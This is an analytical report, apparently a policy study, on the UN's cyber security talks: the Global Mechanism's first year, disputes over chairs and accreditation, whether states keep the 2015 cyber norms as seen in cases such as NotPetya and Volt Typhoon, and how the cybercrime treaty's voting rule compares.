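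More than half of the UN's members have joined the directory, and a delegate from Zimbabwe fairly called it one of the group's most practical achievements. But its value depends on governments using it during real incidents, and how often they have done so is hard to establish. The UN has tested the contacts and organised a simulation exercise, but there seems to be no public count of real calls, which governments have good reason to keep quiet. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), from the cyber diplomacy research project EU Cyber Direct, lists turning the directory into a working tool for crisis communication among the tasks of the next few years, which suggests it isn't one yet.

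### What the final report settled

Governments adopted the final report on 11 July 2025, settling the dispute over what would replace the working group. The new body is permanent and focuses on carrying out existing commitments, as France and its partners had wanted. It makes every decision by consensus and leaves negotiation to governments, as Russia had insisted. There would be only one forum from then on, and Gafoor urged delegations to keep it that way.

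Other proposals failed or went to the new body unresolved. Negotiators had argued over a checklist to help governments carry out the norms, and the European Union was still asking for improvements to it in March 2026. They had also discussed a UN fund for cyber assistance, which many developing countries wanted, without settling how it would work. During the last week they debated how many thematic groups the new body should have. According to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), France proposed groups that would work across topics. The final text provides for two groups, neither devoted to international law.

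The UN's work on international law lagged behind what governments were doing on their own. Finland told the new body's first meeting that more than half of UN members had set out positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. The European Union wanted the UN's conclusions to reflect this. Cuba repeated its objection to applying humanitarian law to cyberspace.

The final report was also vague on points that soon mattered. States described their commitments as a "cumulative and evolving framework", which a government could cite to support either carrying out the existing norms or adding new ones. They also did not specify who would choose the leaders of the thematic groups, and this became the main dispute of the following year. Iran later recalled that an early draft had let the chair appoint them and that negotiators had removed the provision because it lacked consensus.

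### The Global Mechanism

The General Assembly endorsed the plan for the Global Mechanism in resolution 80/16 in December 2025. It deals with five topics: threats, norms, international law, measures to build confidence between states, and help for governments with fewer resources. The Global Mechanism meets for two weeks a year, one for a plenary and one for its thematic groups. According to *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) by Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation that follows the talks, each five-year cycle has two phases of two years followed by a review conference. Each phase has a new chair.

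The two thematic groups have overlapping mandates. One addresses specific security problems and the other capacity-building, the UN's term for training and assistance, but both are to draw on all five topics. They will continue until the first review conference, in 2030, which will decide how many groups to have and what they should cover. As EU Cyber Direct points out, the conference may change how the Global Mechanism works, but the Mechanism does not need a new mandate to continue.

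Because the cyber body is permanent, negotiators should no longer have to argue over what will succeed it, as they did in both working groups. A majority in the Assembly could still vote to create a rival forum, as it did in 2018, but governments would have to explain why they needed one.

### The quarrels of March 2026

The first meeting, on 30 and 31 March, was purely organisational. On 13 March, UNODA had written to all states proposing Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as chair, and no state had objected by the deadline. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) records Russia's complaint that nobody had authorised this procedure and that it had discouraged other candidates. Russia did not block her election. López also co-chairs the UN's new Dialogue on AI governance.

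States next disagreed over the agenda for July. Iran and Russia wanted the item on the five topics to follow paragraph 9 of the 2024 outline more precisely. The European Union and Canada replied that the draft already cited the relevant documents and that singling out one paragraph would reopen the agreement. The United States preferred to leave the matter to the July meeting.

Delegations argued most about who would lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. López proposed to consult widely and then appoint two co-facilitators for each group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The posts matter because the co-facilitators will steer discussions and carry recommendations to the plenary. The European Union, Egypt, Senegal, Nigeria and others supported her proposal. Russia, Iran, China,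 Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba wanted all members to approve the appointments by consensus. Russia also pointed out that developed countries make up less than a fifth of the membership but would get half the posts.

The meeting ended without agreement on the agenda or the appointments. López later found a compromise on the agenda, which the July plenary adopted without objection for both 2026 and 2027. The item now refers "in particular" to paragraph 9, so Iran and Russia got the reference they wanted. On 29 June she appointed the co-facilitators without consensus, naming officials from Australia and Egypt to lead the group on security problems, and from Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the one on capacity-building.

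### The July plenary

Women made half of the 324 statements at the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, up from about a third early in the OEWG process. A fellowship programme funded by several Western governments accounts for part of the increase. Saudi Arabia launched another programme to help delegations take part.

On the first day, Nicaragua, speaking also for Russia, China, Iran and four other governments, dissociated itself from the way López had chosen the co-facilitators and refused to treat it as a precedent. Russia said it did not recognise the decision, but the co-facilitators stayed and the session continued. López had got around the veto, at least on a question of procedure, by using the chair's powers of organisation instead of asking for a decision.

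It may not work on questions of substance. Russia said it would regard any report from the thematic groups as illegitimate unless states approved it unanimously, according to the United Nations' automated transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). In any case, the plenary can adopt the groups' recommendations only by consensus.

According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), delegations' main concerns in the debate on threats included ransomware, critical infrastructure and the use of AI to find weaknesses and speed up attacks. Delegations shared some common ground on practical help. Russia proposed UN cyber exercises for developing countries, and the European Union offered to host simulation exercises.

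Progress on the web portal was slow. States began discussing it in 2022 and agreed in 2025 to build it in stages. In July 2026 the UN secretariat reported that India had pledged money to build and maintain it, which was allowing work to proceed despite the UN's cash shortage. Most cyber assistance still comes from outside the Global Mechanism. The European Union alone has committed €140 million to projects around the world, according to *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

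### Fifty organisations kept out

Outside organisations had until 30 April to apply for accreditation, the formal admission they need to attend plenaries. Governments then had until 20 May to object. Ninety-two organisations applied and 50 were rejected, 43 of them because Russia objected. The European Union's *EU Statement* (EEAS, 2026) gives different figures, with 43 objections among 70 applicants. Canada said the number of objections was higher than in any recent UN cyber talks. López consulted the eight governments that had objected and suggested they speak to the organisations concerned, but none changed its position.

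In July, Russia gave only a general explanation. It said the organisations it had refused made unfounded political accusations about who was behind cyber attacks, or spread propaganda against particular countries. The rules require participants to avoid politicising the talks, but publicly naming those responsible for attacks is one of the main ways a norm acquires force. Russia's reading of the rules would therefore exclude organisations for helping to enforce the norms under discussion. The explanation also fits some cases poorly. Poland said one of the excluded organisations was a university centre for international law in Łódź, and denied that the centre did either of the things Russia described. The United Kingdom counted six organisations on Russia's list that had held accreditation in the OEWG.

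The European Union also used the veto. Estonia objected on its behalf to Positive Technologies, a Russian security company under EU sanctions, citing the company's ties to Russia's Federal Security Service. Russia protested against the exclusion of Russian organisations. Estonia published its reasons, so other governments could dispute them. Kiribati, a small Pacific state that relies on outside experts, asked every objector to do the same, and its delegate said that unexplained objections did other states a great deal of harm.

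Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, argue that excluding experts hurts poorer governments most, because richer ones can consult their own companies and researchers. Both writers belong to organisations that Russia or another government blocked, but two member states, Kiribati and New Zealand, made much the same argument. The blocked organisations can still submit written comments and apply again next year. Any that gain accreditation will keep it until the end of the five-year cycle.

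Governments also disagree over whether the veto applies in the thematic groups. Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom said it does not, because the groups are informal. China wanted the same rules everywhere, warning that the groups would otherwise become little more than a workshop and governments would not trust their results. Iran and Russia wanted to limit outside speakers to accredited organisations. The text supports Canada's reading, since the accreditation rules published by UNODA mention only plenaries and review conferences, while the mandates of both groups provide for "other stakeholders" to take part.

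### Russia's case for a treaty

The old question of whether states need new binding rules underlies the procedural disputes. In July, according to namib.online, Russia again stressed the need for legally binding agreements. Iran had said in March that the question could not be put off indefinitely, and Cuba also called for binding obligations. Russia cited the UN convention on cybercrime as a model.

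That convention shows that the UN can still produce a treaty on a digital subject, but it is a poor guide to whether states will agree on a treaty governing their own behaviour. It deals with crime by individuals and police cooperation, whereas a treaty on state behaviour would limit what governments may do. The committee that drafted the convention could also vote if it failed to reach consensus, which the Global Mechanism cannot do.

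Most governments that spoke in March wanted to focus on carrying out what states had already agreed. According to Digital Watch, only China gave equal weight to developing the framework further. Because states are so divided and each holds a veto, the Global Mechanism has almost no chance of producing a treaty before 2030. Russia can keep a treaty on the agenda and use the consensus rule to resist texts it dislikes. Opponents of a treaty can refuse to negotiate one without having to defend that refusal in a vote.

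### Patient building or self-preservation

The European Union's diplomatic service calls the creation of the Global Mechanism the most significant institutional development in this field in decades. The case for patience is that rival powers agreed by consensus on a permanent forum during a war, when many other negotiations were breaking down. Governments that had no seat in the expert groups now speak regularly and know when the next meeting will be. Every UN member has repeatedly reaffirmed the eleven norms. Little of this looked likely after the failure of 2017.

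Sceptics can argue that these meetings added little. States have agreed no new norm since 2015. The open groups' most detailed agreements were about their own successor, and in the Global Mechanism's first year governments fought hardest over who would lead its groups and who could attend. Global Partners Digital asked in 2025, and again in 2026, whether the benefits of consensus outweighed its drawbacks.

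Making the cyber body permanent could make the problem worse. EU Cyber Direct argues that expiring mandates forced states to agree on a text before time ran out, and that the Global Mechanism has lost that pressure. The 2025 final report supports this, since states adopted it on the last day of the last session. A review conference four years away is a much weaker deadline. But the old groups could blame their thin results on having to negotiate a successor, and the Global Mechanism cannot.

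So far, the UN cyber talks have given small states a place in the negotiations and kept hostile governments talking to each other, both worthwhile results. They have not produced agreement on the questions that divided the experts in 2017, and nothing in the Global Mechanism's design makes such agreement easier.

The thematic groups, due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, offer the first chance to move beyond procedure. One will discuss new technological threats to critical infrastructure, and the other the basic skills and institutions needed to protect it. López has asked governments to nominate experts and has sent out questions in advance. Any recommendations go to the 2027 plenary, where Russia, the United States or any other member can block them. The years spent on procedure will seem justified if the plenary adopts a few specific recommendations, such as a common procedure for asking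 another government for help during an attack, but if it merely notes that the groups met, the sceptics' account of the Global Mechanism's purpose will be more convincing.

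## Whether states keep the cyber norms they agreed

No government has openly rejected the eleven cyber norms of 2015. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) reviewed more than 800 interventions on them in the last working group and found complaints but no outright opposition. Cuba and Iran thought too few states had written the norms, and Russia argued that voluntary commitments favoured countries with stronger cyber capabilities.

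States have agreed to the norms and reaffirmed them, but it is much less clear whether governments have adopted them at home, follow them abroad, or respond when others break them.

### Adoption at home

UNIDIR runs a voluntary survey in which governments list the steps they have taken to implement the 2015 recommendations and the difficulties they have met. Governments may publish their answers, but *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026) found that only Czechia has done so. Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom have published papers linking their measures to particular norms.

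A government can carry out a norm without publishing anything, and officials from Ghana and South Korea told the working group that the survey had helped them make policy. But outsiders can check the claims of only a handful of states, and even those states' papers need careful reading. Russia's paper, for example, reviews its national legislation against the norms, but a country can make progress at home while its hackers attack another country's infrastructure.

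The working group could not agree on how to track progress. Russia and Iran opposed tools for carrying out the existing norms, and the group's 2025 final report does not mention UNIDIR's survey. The United States and Egypt were among those with reservations about the chair's checklist.

Regional bodies have done more to turn the norms into specific tasks. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2025) published a checklist that divides the work on each norm into policy, operational, technical, legal and diplomatic steps, and suggests which agencies should review them. The African Union has been working on its own guidelines in 2026, and the European Union prepared an account of its measures for the Global Mechanism's July session.

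Pawlak identified 55 activities at EU level that support the norms. The most solid are laws backed by enforcement, such as a directive that requires organisations in 18 sectors to report serious cyber incidents. Pawlak counted any measure that served a norm's aims, whether or not its drafters had the UN in mind. He found that the EU rarely presents such measures as contributions to the UN framework. Some are older than the norms. Europol's cybercrime centre opened in 2013, and the European Commission proposed its first directive on network security the same year. Europe would probably have passed most of these laws anyway to protect its own hospitals and power companies.

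The EU has also made more progress with norms that call for action than with norms that call for restraint. Under norm (f), against damaging critical infrastructure, Pawlak's examples include a common list of critical sectors, a 2024 declaration on international law and regular meetings of military cyber commanders. None of these stops a member state from attacking a foreign power grid, and EU institutions have little say because defence remains a national responsibility. A military doctrine that put foreign civilian infrastructure off limits in peacetime would be better evidence of restraint, but governments seldom publish their targeting rules.

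More governments are publishing their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counted 37 states with published positions in October 2026, just under a fifth of UN members. Finland's much higher figure, more than half the membership, presumably includes the joint positions of the African Union and the European Union, which together cover about 80 states. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea all released positions shortly before the working group's last session in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

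Publishing a position makes it easier to hold a government to its word, but governments can still disagree. In the working group, the Netherlands described the duty to stop attacks launched from a state's own territory as a legal obligation, while Israel considered it a voluntary norm.

### What the incident counts show

Schulze (2022) noted that estimates of the number of cyber operations range from thousands to billions a year. Two public datasets use stricter definitions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* lists operations that a state is suspected of sponsoring. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg, records incidents with a political dimension, whoever was behind them, according to its *Methodology*.

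| | Council on Foreign Relations | EuRepoC |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Publicly known state-sponsored operations since 2005 | Publicly reported incidents since 2000 that affected a political target, had a state or political motive behind them, or became a political issue |
| How it is built | Staff combine existing lists with government, company and press reports | Specialists in computer forensics, politics and law code each incident on 60 criteria |
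| Main change in scope | None stated | Since February 2023, all attacks on critical infrastructure, including ordinary crime |
| Main gaps | Secret operations, and victims outside the English-speaking world | Undetected or undisclosed incidents, and much ransomware against companies |

The Council acknowledges that its tracker is biased towards attacks on English-speaking countries. The tracker probably also misses many attacks by those countries, since Western security companies supply much of the evidence. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 77 per cent of the suspected operations. Blame can also change. Investigators first attributed a 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde to a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate. French intelligence's suspicion of Russia became public only months later.

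Neither dataset shows state hacking declining after 2015. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks* reports that the tracker launched in 2017 with nearly 200 incidents and 16 suspected sponsor countries. The tracker now lists 34 countries. The number of operations it recorded rose from 76 in 2019 to 147 in 2022, a figure given in Hoaxlines' *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022*. Russia invaded Ukraine that year, and the war drew unusually close attention from security companies.

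EuRepoC's numbers also rose, but Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, attribute part of the increase since 2023 to broader inclusion criteria. For 2025, the most recent full year, Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026), in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, counted 179 operations against EU targets, down from 211 in 2024, and 480 against targets elsewhere, down from 583. One year of decline is not enough to establish a trend.

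A rising total does not show that states are breaking the norms, because most of these operations are espionage, which the norms do not clearly forbid. According to WiredGov's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, hackers linked to the Chinese state were among those who used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software in July 2025 to break into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. If they were only spying, they may not have broken any of the eleven norms. More countries also have hackers and more targets are online than in 2015, and investigators have become better at finding intrusions. Any of these changes would raise the total even if every government had become more restrained.

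The type of operation is more informative. Rottinger and colleagues found that over 69 per cent of operations by Russian actors against EU members in 2025 included some disruption, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. Much of this was crude flooding of websites with traffic, which does little lasting harm, but the increase is still a move towards activity that the norms discourage. Judging whether governments respect the prohibition on damaging infrastructure requires looking at particular attacks.

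### Attacks on critical infrastructure

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the new norms, hackers took over control systems at Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. Western governments helped to investigate but did not formally accuse Russia until 2020, when the European Union imposed sanctions on the responsible unit of Russian military intelligence and American prosecutors charged six of its officers. By then the unit, which researchers call Sandworm, had attacked Ukraine many times. EuRepoC (2023) lists operations in 2015 against a media company, the state railway and Kyiv's main airport. In December 2016 the unit caused another power cut, this time in Kyiv.

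Because norm (f) includes a condition about international law, Russia could have argued that a power network was a lawful target in its conflict with Ukraine. Russia denied involvement and never made this argument, which would have been weak for an attack that cut off power to households far from the front.

NotPetya, the second major case, spread much further. On 27 June 2017, a few days after that year's expert group had failed to agree, hackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to release malware that looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It disabled ministries, banks and companies in Ukraine, then spread through corporate networks to firms around the world, including the shipping company Maersk. The White House later estimated the damage at about 10 billion US dollars.

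In February 2018 the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand blamed Russia for the NotPetya malware attack. The Australian Government (2018) condemned the malware's use against "critical infrastructure and businesses", wording close to that of norm (f). The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences" in a statement that The Cipher Brief reprinted, but it did not mention the UN or its norms.

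ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence research centre, made the connection for them in a commentary arguing that Russia had broken norms it had agreed to. The commentary's summary of norm (f) left out the condition about international law, but Russia did not use this omission in its defence. The Russian embassy in London instead said the British accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

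The promised consequences were sanctions, which the United States imposed on Russian military intelligence in March 2018, citing NotPetya and interference in the 2016 election. The EU followed more than two years later. The accusations had little immediate effect. *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, published by the UK Foreign Office in October 2018, lists an attempt by the same intelligence service to break into the Foreign Office's own computers in March 2018, the month after Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya.

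The Chinese case is different because nobody reported any damage. In May 2023 Microsoft, the United States and its closest intelligence partners disclosed that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered American infrastructure networks. In February 2024 US agencies said the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water operators, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied the accusation.

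This probably did not violate norm (f), because the group had apparently neither damaged the infrastructure nor impaired its use. The US agencies issued technical advice to operators, and the FBI obtained a court order to remove the group's malware from hundreds of American routers. Neither step relied on the UN norms. The United States may also have had reasons not to push for a broader reading of the norm, since the *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed its own code inside Russia's power grid.

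Preparation makes a sudden attack on a power grid possible, but the norm does not cover it. A government may therefore spend years getting into position for such an attack without violating the norm.

### The 2015 understanding between the United States and China

The strongest evidence that a cyber norm changed a state's behaviour comes from outside the UN. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China or working for the Chinese state. It recorded about 60 network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. The American and Chinese presidents had announced their understanding against commercial cyber theft in September 2015, and leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the same rule that November.

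The presidents' announcement may not fully explain the decline, which FireEye found had begun in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. There are several other explanations.

American pressure may explain the fall in Chinese hacking, which began soon after the United States charged Chinese officers in May 2014 and continued while Washington was preparing sanctions. If so, China was responding to a threat, and the understanding formalised a reduction that was already under way. Another explanation is that President Xi was fighting corruption in the armed forces and reorganising them, which probably reduced hacking by officers for private profit and brought the remaining units under tighter control.

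The hacking may also have changed more than it declined. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and much of the work later passed to China's civilian intelligence service and its contractors, who were harder to detect. Some hackers may have turned to other countries. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported 194 Chinese attacks on Russian industries such as defence and aviation in the first seven months of 2016, compared with 72 in all of 2015.

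Compliance was never complete. CrowdStrike, another American security company, detected Chinese intrusions at technology and pharmaceutical firms within three weeks of the announcement, starting the day after it. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems.

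The understanding probably helped to keep commercial theft down for a year or two. It gave Chinese leaders a public commitment to enforce on their own hackers, and it gave American officials a specific promise to cite. But most of the measured fall in theft came before the understanding, and the restraint weakened as relations worsened. At most, this is evidence that a bilateral deal backed by the threat of sanctions can work, and the UN deserves little of the credit.

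### Accusation as enforcement

Supporters of voluntary norms expect them to work differently from laws. They argue that a norm lets the victim of an attack cite a standard the attacker has already accepted. Other governments can then join the accusation without taking sides in a private quarrel, and the attacker faces sanctions or damage to its reputation. Over time, governments come to expect these consequences and hold back.

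The first part of this account has some support. Critics complained that voluntary norms had little consequence and that states had not defined terms such as "critical infrastructure". A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2018) suggested that the NotPetya accusations partly answered these complaints. EuRepoC calls NotPetya a turning point in governments' willingness to blame Sandworm publicly. According to Pawlak, many of the EU's later statements on attacks against its members and partners refer explicitly to the UN framework.

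An accusation against Iran came closest to using norm (f) as intended. In July 2022 hackers shut down Albanian government websites and online services. That September Albania blamed Iran and cut off diplomatic relations. The White House said Iran had disregarded the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Within days of Albania's announcement, hackers disabled the computer system at its border crossings, and Albania again blamed Iran. The supporters' theory failed this direct test, because naming the offender, citing the norm and imposing penalties did not prevent a second attack.

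Accusing Russia has not stopped the attacks either. The Viasat hack of 2022 came after four years of accusations, sanctions and criminal charges. On 29 December 2025, ten years after the first cyberattack to cut power in Ukraine, hackers tried to disable parts of Poland's energy system. Rottinger and colleagues attribute the attempt to Sandworm. Polish defenders prevented a blackout.

There are signs of restraint, but they are hard to attribute to the norms. Microsoft observed in 2022 that Russia had mostly confined its destructive malware to particular networks inside Ukraine, unlike NotPetya. Accusations may have contributed, but NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, so Russia had its own reasons to avoid a repeat.

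Direct pressure did once produce the cooperation against criminals that states agreed to in norm (d). In June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 sectors that he said were off limits to hackers, and threatened to respond if they were attacked. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation ended.

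Accusers have also been inconsistent, which weakens the test. Rottinger and colleagues found no statement issued in 2025 in which several countries jointly assessed who was responsible for a specific attack on an EU member. Only one incident, a Chinese intrusion into the Czech foreign ministry's network, drew a political response from more than one EU member. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and let water out for hours, but other European governments issued no statement of solidarity. An accusation does little to deter an attacker who expects this kind of response.

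Russia's use of apparently independent hackers adds to the difficulty. Norm (f) says states should not "knowingly support" attacks on infrastructure, so an accuser must prove a link to the government, which can take years. The group NoName057(16) appeared in March 2022 and presented itself as a band of volunteers. In December 2025 the United States and its partners, including at least nine EU members, said publicly that an organisation created on the Kremlin's behalf had set it up. Police in several countries had raided the group in July 2025, but it announced it was back less than a week after the operation ended.

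The rule against damaging infrastructure only partly meets the definition of a durable norm. States still affirm it and sometimes cite it against an offender. Under the test that Zimmermann and colleagues propose, Russia and Iran have done it limited harm, because they deny the attacks instead of claiming a right to carry them out. But few if any governments have published rules that apply it to their own hackers. The companion norm on protecting one's own infrastructure has held up much better, since voters and companies already want governments to do this.

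States also disagree about who may make an accusation and on what evidence. The expert groups had said only that accusations should be substantiated. Kastelic reports that in the later working group Russia said accusations "must be proven" with indisputable technical facts, while the United States, Germany and France argued that attribution is a sovereign decision. Cuba, China and Pakistan proposed an impartial international body to judge such claims. States could rarely meet Russia's standard without revealing how their intelligence agencies obtained the evidence, and an international body would depend on states to share that evidence with it. The 2025 final report does not record the discussion.

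## Which design features made a difference

In the cyber security talks any one government could block a text, and those talks have produced no new norm since 2015. A separate UN negotiation on cybercrime during the same years let governments vote if they failed to agree, and it ended in a treaty. This suggests that the decision rule matters more than most other features of a forum. But the two negotiations covered different subjects, so governments may have wanted one agreement more than the other.

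### Eight features side by side

The table compares seven forums on eight design features, with each forum's result in the last row. The "enhanced-cooperation groups" are the two working groups that tried to give meaning to the Tunis promise to put governments on an equal footing.

| | WSIS | IGF | Enhanced-cooperation groups | GGEs | OEWGs | Global Mechanism | Cybercrime committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
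| Membership | All states | Anyone who registers | 22 states and 20 others (second group) | 15 to 25 states | All states | All states | All states |
| Decision rule | Consensus | No decisions | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds |
| Duty to produce a text | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a treaty |
| Length of mandate | Two summits, then reviews | Temporary until 2025, now permanent | One to two years | One to two years | Until 2021, then until 2025 | Permanent | Until it delivered a draft |
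| Access for non-governments | Could speak and submit papers, but not negotiate | Equal to governments | Seats in the group | None | Formal sessions, unless one state objects | Formal sessions, unless one state objects | From a list approved by states, with no one-state veto |
| Funding | ITU and voluntary contributions | Donors and the host country | UN secretariat | UN budget | UN budget | UN budget, with donors for the web portal | UN budget |
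| Review clause | Every ten years | Before each renewal | None | None | None | Every five years | By the treaty's members |
| Tie to bodies that can act | UN agencies | Weak | A UN commission, which can only recommend | General Assembly, which can only recommend | General Assembly, which can only recommend | General Assembly, which can only recommend | National parliaments and police |
| Result | Declarations, twice reaffirmed | Twenty meetings, almost no recommendations | No recommendations | Four reports from six groups | Two final reports, no new norm | No recommendations yet | A treaty, not yet in force |

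No two of these forums differ in only one feature, so no comparison between them can isolate that feature's effect. The most useful comparisons are between forums with nearly the same design but different results, or different designs but the same result.

### Same format, opposite results

The expert groups of 2015, 2017 and 2021 all had the same small, closed format, but only the 2017 group failed to agree. The format therefore doesn't explain the difference, and it is clearly not enough to secure agreement.

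A two-thirds voting rule would probably have saved the 2017 report, since all but a few experts accepted the chair's final compromise. But it would have overridden the objections of Cuba and, reportedly, of Russia and China. A text on how states should behave in cyberspace is worth much less if two of the leading cyber powers have voted against it.

Two UN groups reported in 2021, a closed one of 25 states and one open to all members, and both reached agreement. This suggests that neither size nor privacy decides whether a group can agree. Rivalry between the groups' sponsors probably helped both, but it can't be essential, because the next open group had no competitor and still agreed on a final report.

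The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and the two enhanced-cooperation groups all grew out of the Tunis Agenda. Governments did not require the IGF to reach agreement, and they renewed it twice before making it permanent. They asked the enhanced-cooperation groups for recommendations, and neither group produced any. Members who must produce a text have to settle disagreements that a discussion meeting can leave open. The groups also had a harder task, since they had to define the role of governments, while the IGF could discuss that question without resolving it.

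The IGF's survival is a modest achievement and does not prove that forums do better when they don't have to produce a text. The eleven norms, which governments cite against one another, came from groups that had to write a report. The IGF has produced nothing that governments use in this way. Requiring a text therefore raises both the possible gain and the risk that a forum produces nothing.

### The committee that could vote

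On 27 December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted to create a committee to draft a treaty on cybercrime. The resolution, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019), passed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 states abstaining and 21 not voting. Russia, China and India voted for it, while the United States, Japan and every member of the European Union voted against.

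Opponents could point to an existing treaty, the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2001. It requires members to criminalise a list of offences and has 82 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

Governments then argued over the committee's rules. In May 2021, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*, Russia introduced a draft that relied on the Assembly's ordinary procedure. Its delegate said that "no single delegation will be able to block the consensus". Brazil proposed a stricter rule, under which the committee could adopt text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, but only after the chair reported that every effort at consensus had failed. The Assembly accepted Brazil's amendment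 by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions.

The Assembly also voted 82 to 33, with 43 abstentions, for a British amendment that removed each state's power to exclude an outside organisation. China opposed both amendments. The Assembly then adopted the whole amended resolution without a vote.

Russia's position in that debate is the opposite of the one it now takes in the Global Mechanism, where it insists on unanimity. Governments choose decision rules partly according to whether they expect to win. Russia's side had just won a vote on cybercrime, but it is often in the minority on accreditation and on accusations over cyber attacks.

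The resolution provided for at least six sessions of ten days each, starting in January 2022, and governments needed a second concluding session to finish. By then the war in Ukraine had divided many of them. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* describes how Iran asked at that session for votes on deleting several provisions. One of them, in Article 6, states that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty* reports that 102 states voted to keep it, 23, including Russia and India, voted to delete it, and 26 abstained. Iran lost every vote, and the committee then adopted the whole text on 8 August 2024.

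If all 193 members had voted, blocking the treaty would have taken 65 of them, whereas a single state can block a text under the Global Mechanism's rules. The possibility of a vote also seems to have made the final consensus easier to reach, because an isolated objector had nothing to bargain with. Russia dissociated itself from the title, Nigeria from parts of an article on child sexual abuse material, and Cuba said it did not feel bound by some provisions, but none of them tried to defeat the treaty.

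The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024 (UN, 2024). Ten months later, 72 states signed it in Hanoi. The signatories came from rival camps, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, which noted that the United States did not sign but had not ruled out signing.

Many governments that first opposed the convention later signed it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists 20 new signatures between April and September 2026. Eleven came from governments that had voted in 2019 against starting the talks, including Germany, Canada and the Netherlands. They may have changed their minds because the text turned out better than they feared, or because they wanted a say in how the convention develops.

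Ratification has been slower. The treaty needs 40 parties to take effect, so it has not yet required any state to act. VOV World's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification of cybercrime convention with UN* reported that Viet Nam was among the first three to ratify, in April 2026, and the Dutch database shows no further ratification by the end of September. GI-TOC had expected that reaching 40 "should not take long". More states may ratify soon, since parliaments often need a year or two to change national law.

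### What the treaty cost

The treaty was adopted five years after the vote that created the committee. The negotiators spent at least 60 meeting days on it, about three times as many as an expert group. Small delegations found this hardest. In 2021 the Caribbean states won an amendment that moved some sessions from Vienna to New York and dealt with funding for developing countries to attend.

Critics think the people most harmed will be those whose data governments collect. Walker and Oliveira (2024) explain in *The final call* that many countries wanted wide powers to gather and share electronic evidence, and got them. These powers cover serious crimes committed without a computer, as long as the evidence is electronic. During the talks, New Zealand objected that this went beyond cybercrime.

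Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch called the treaty an "unprecedented surveillance tool without adequate safeguards" (quoted in WorldECR, 2024). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged governments to vote against it in the Assembly. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also called for its rejection, according to ORF America's *UN Adopts First Draft Convention Against Cybercrime*.

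The article on legal assistance strongly supports these critics' case. Costa Rica wanted the treaty to say that a state could refuse to help prosecute a political offence, and France, Canada and the United States backed the idea. Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan opposed it, and the final text leaves it out. A state may still refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty, security or "other essential interests". A government can therefore protect a foreign dissident if it wants to, but the dissident has no such protection if the data is held in a country whose government prefers to cooperate.

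The Council of Europe's *United Nations treaty on cybercrime agreed by the Ad Hoc Committee* was more favourable, calling the agreement an important achievement. Council staff had supported the talks to keep the new treaty consistent with the Budapest Convention and secure minimum safeguards. That is a reason to value the result, but it also means the UN treaty probably gives many of Budapest's 82 parties little more than new partners.

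### Why governments choose the designs they do
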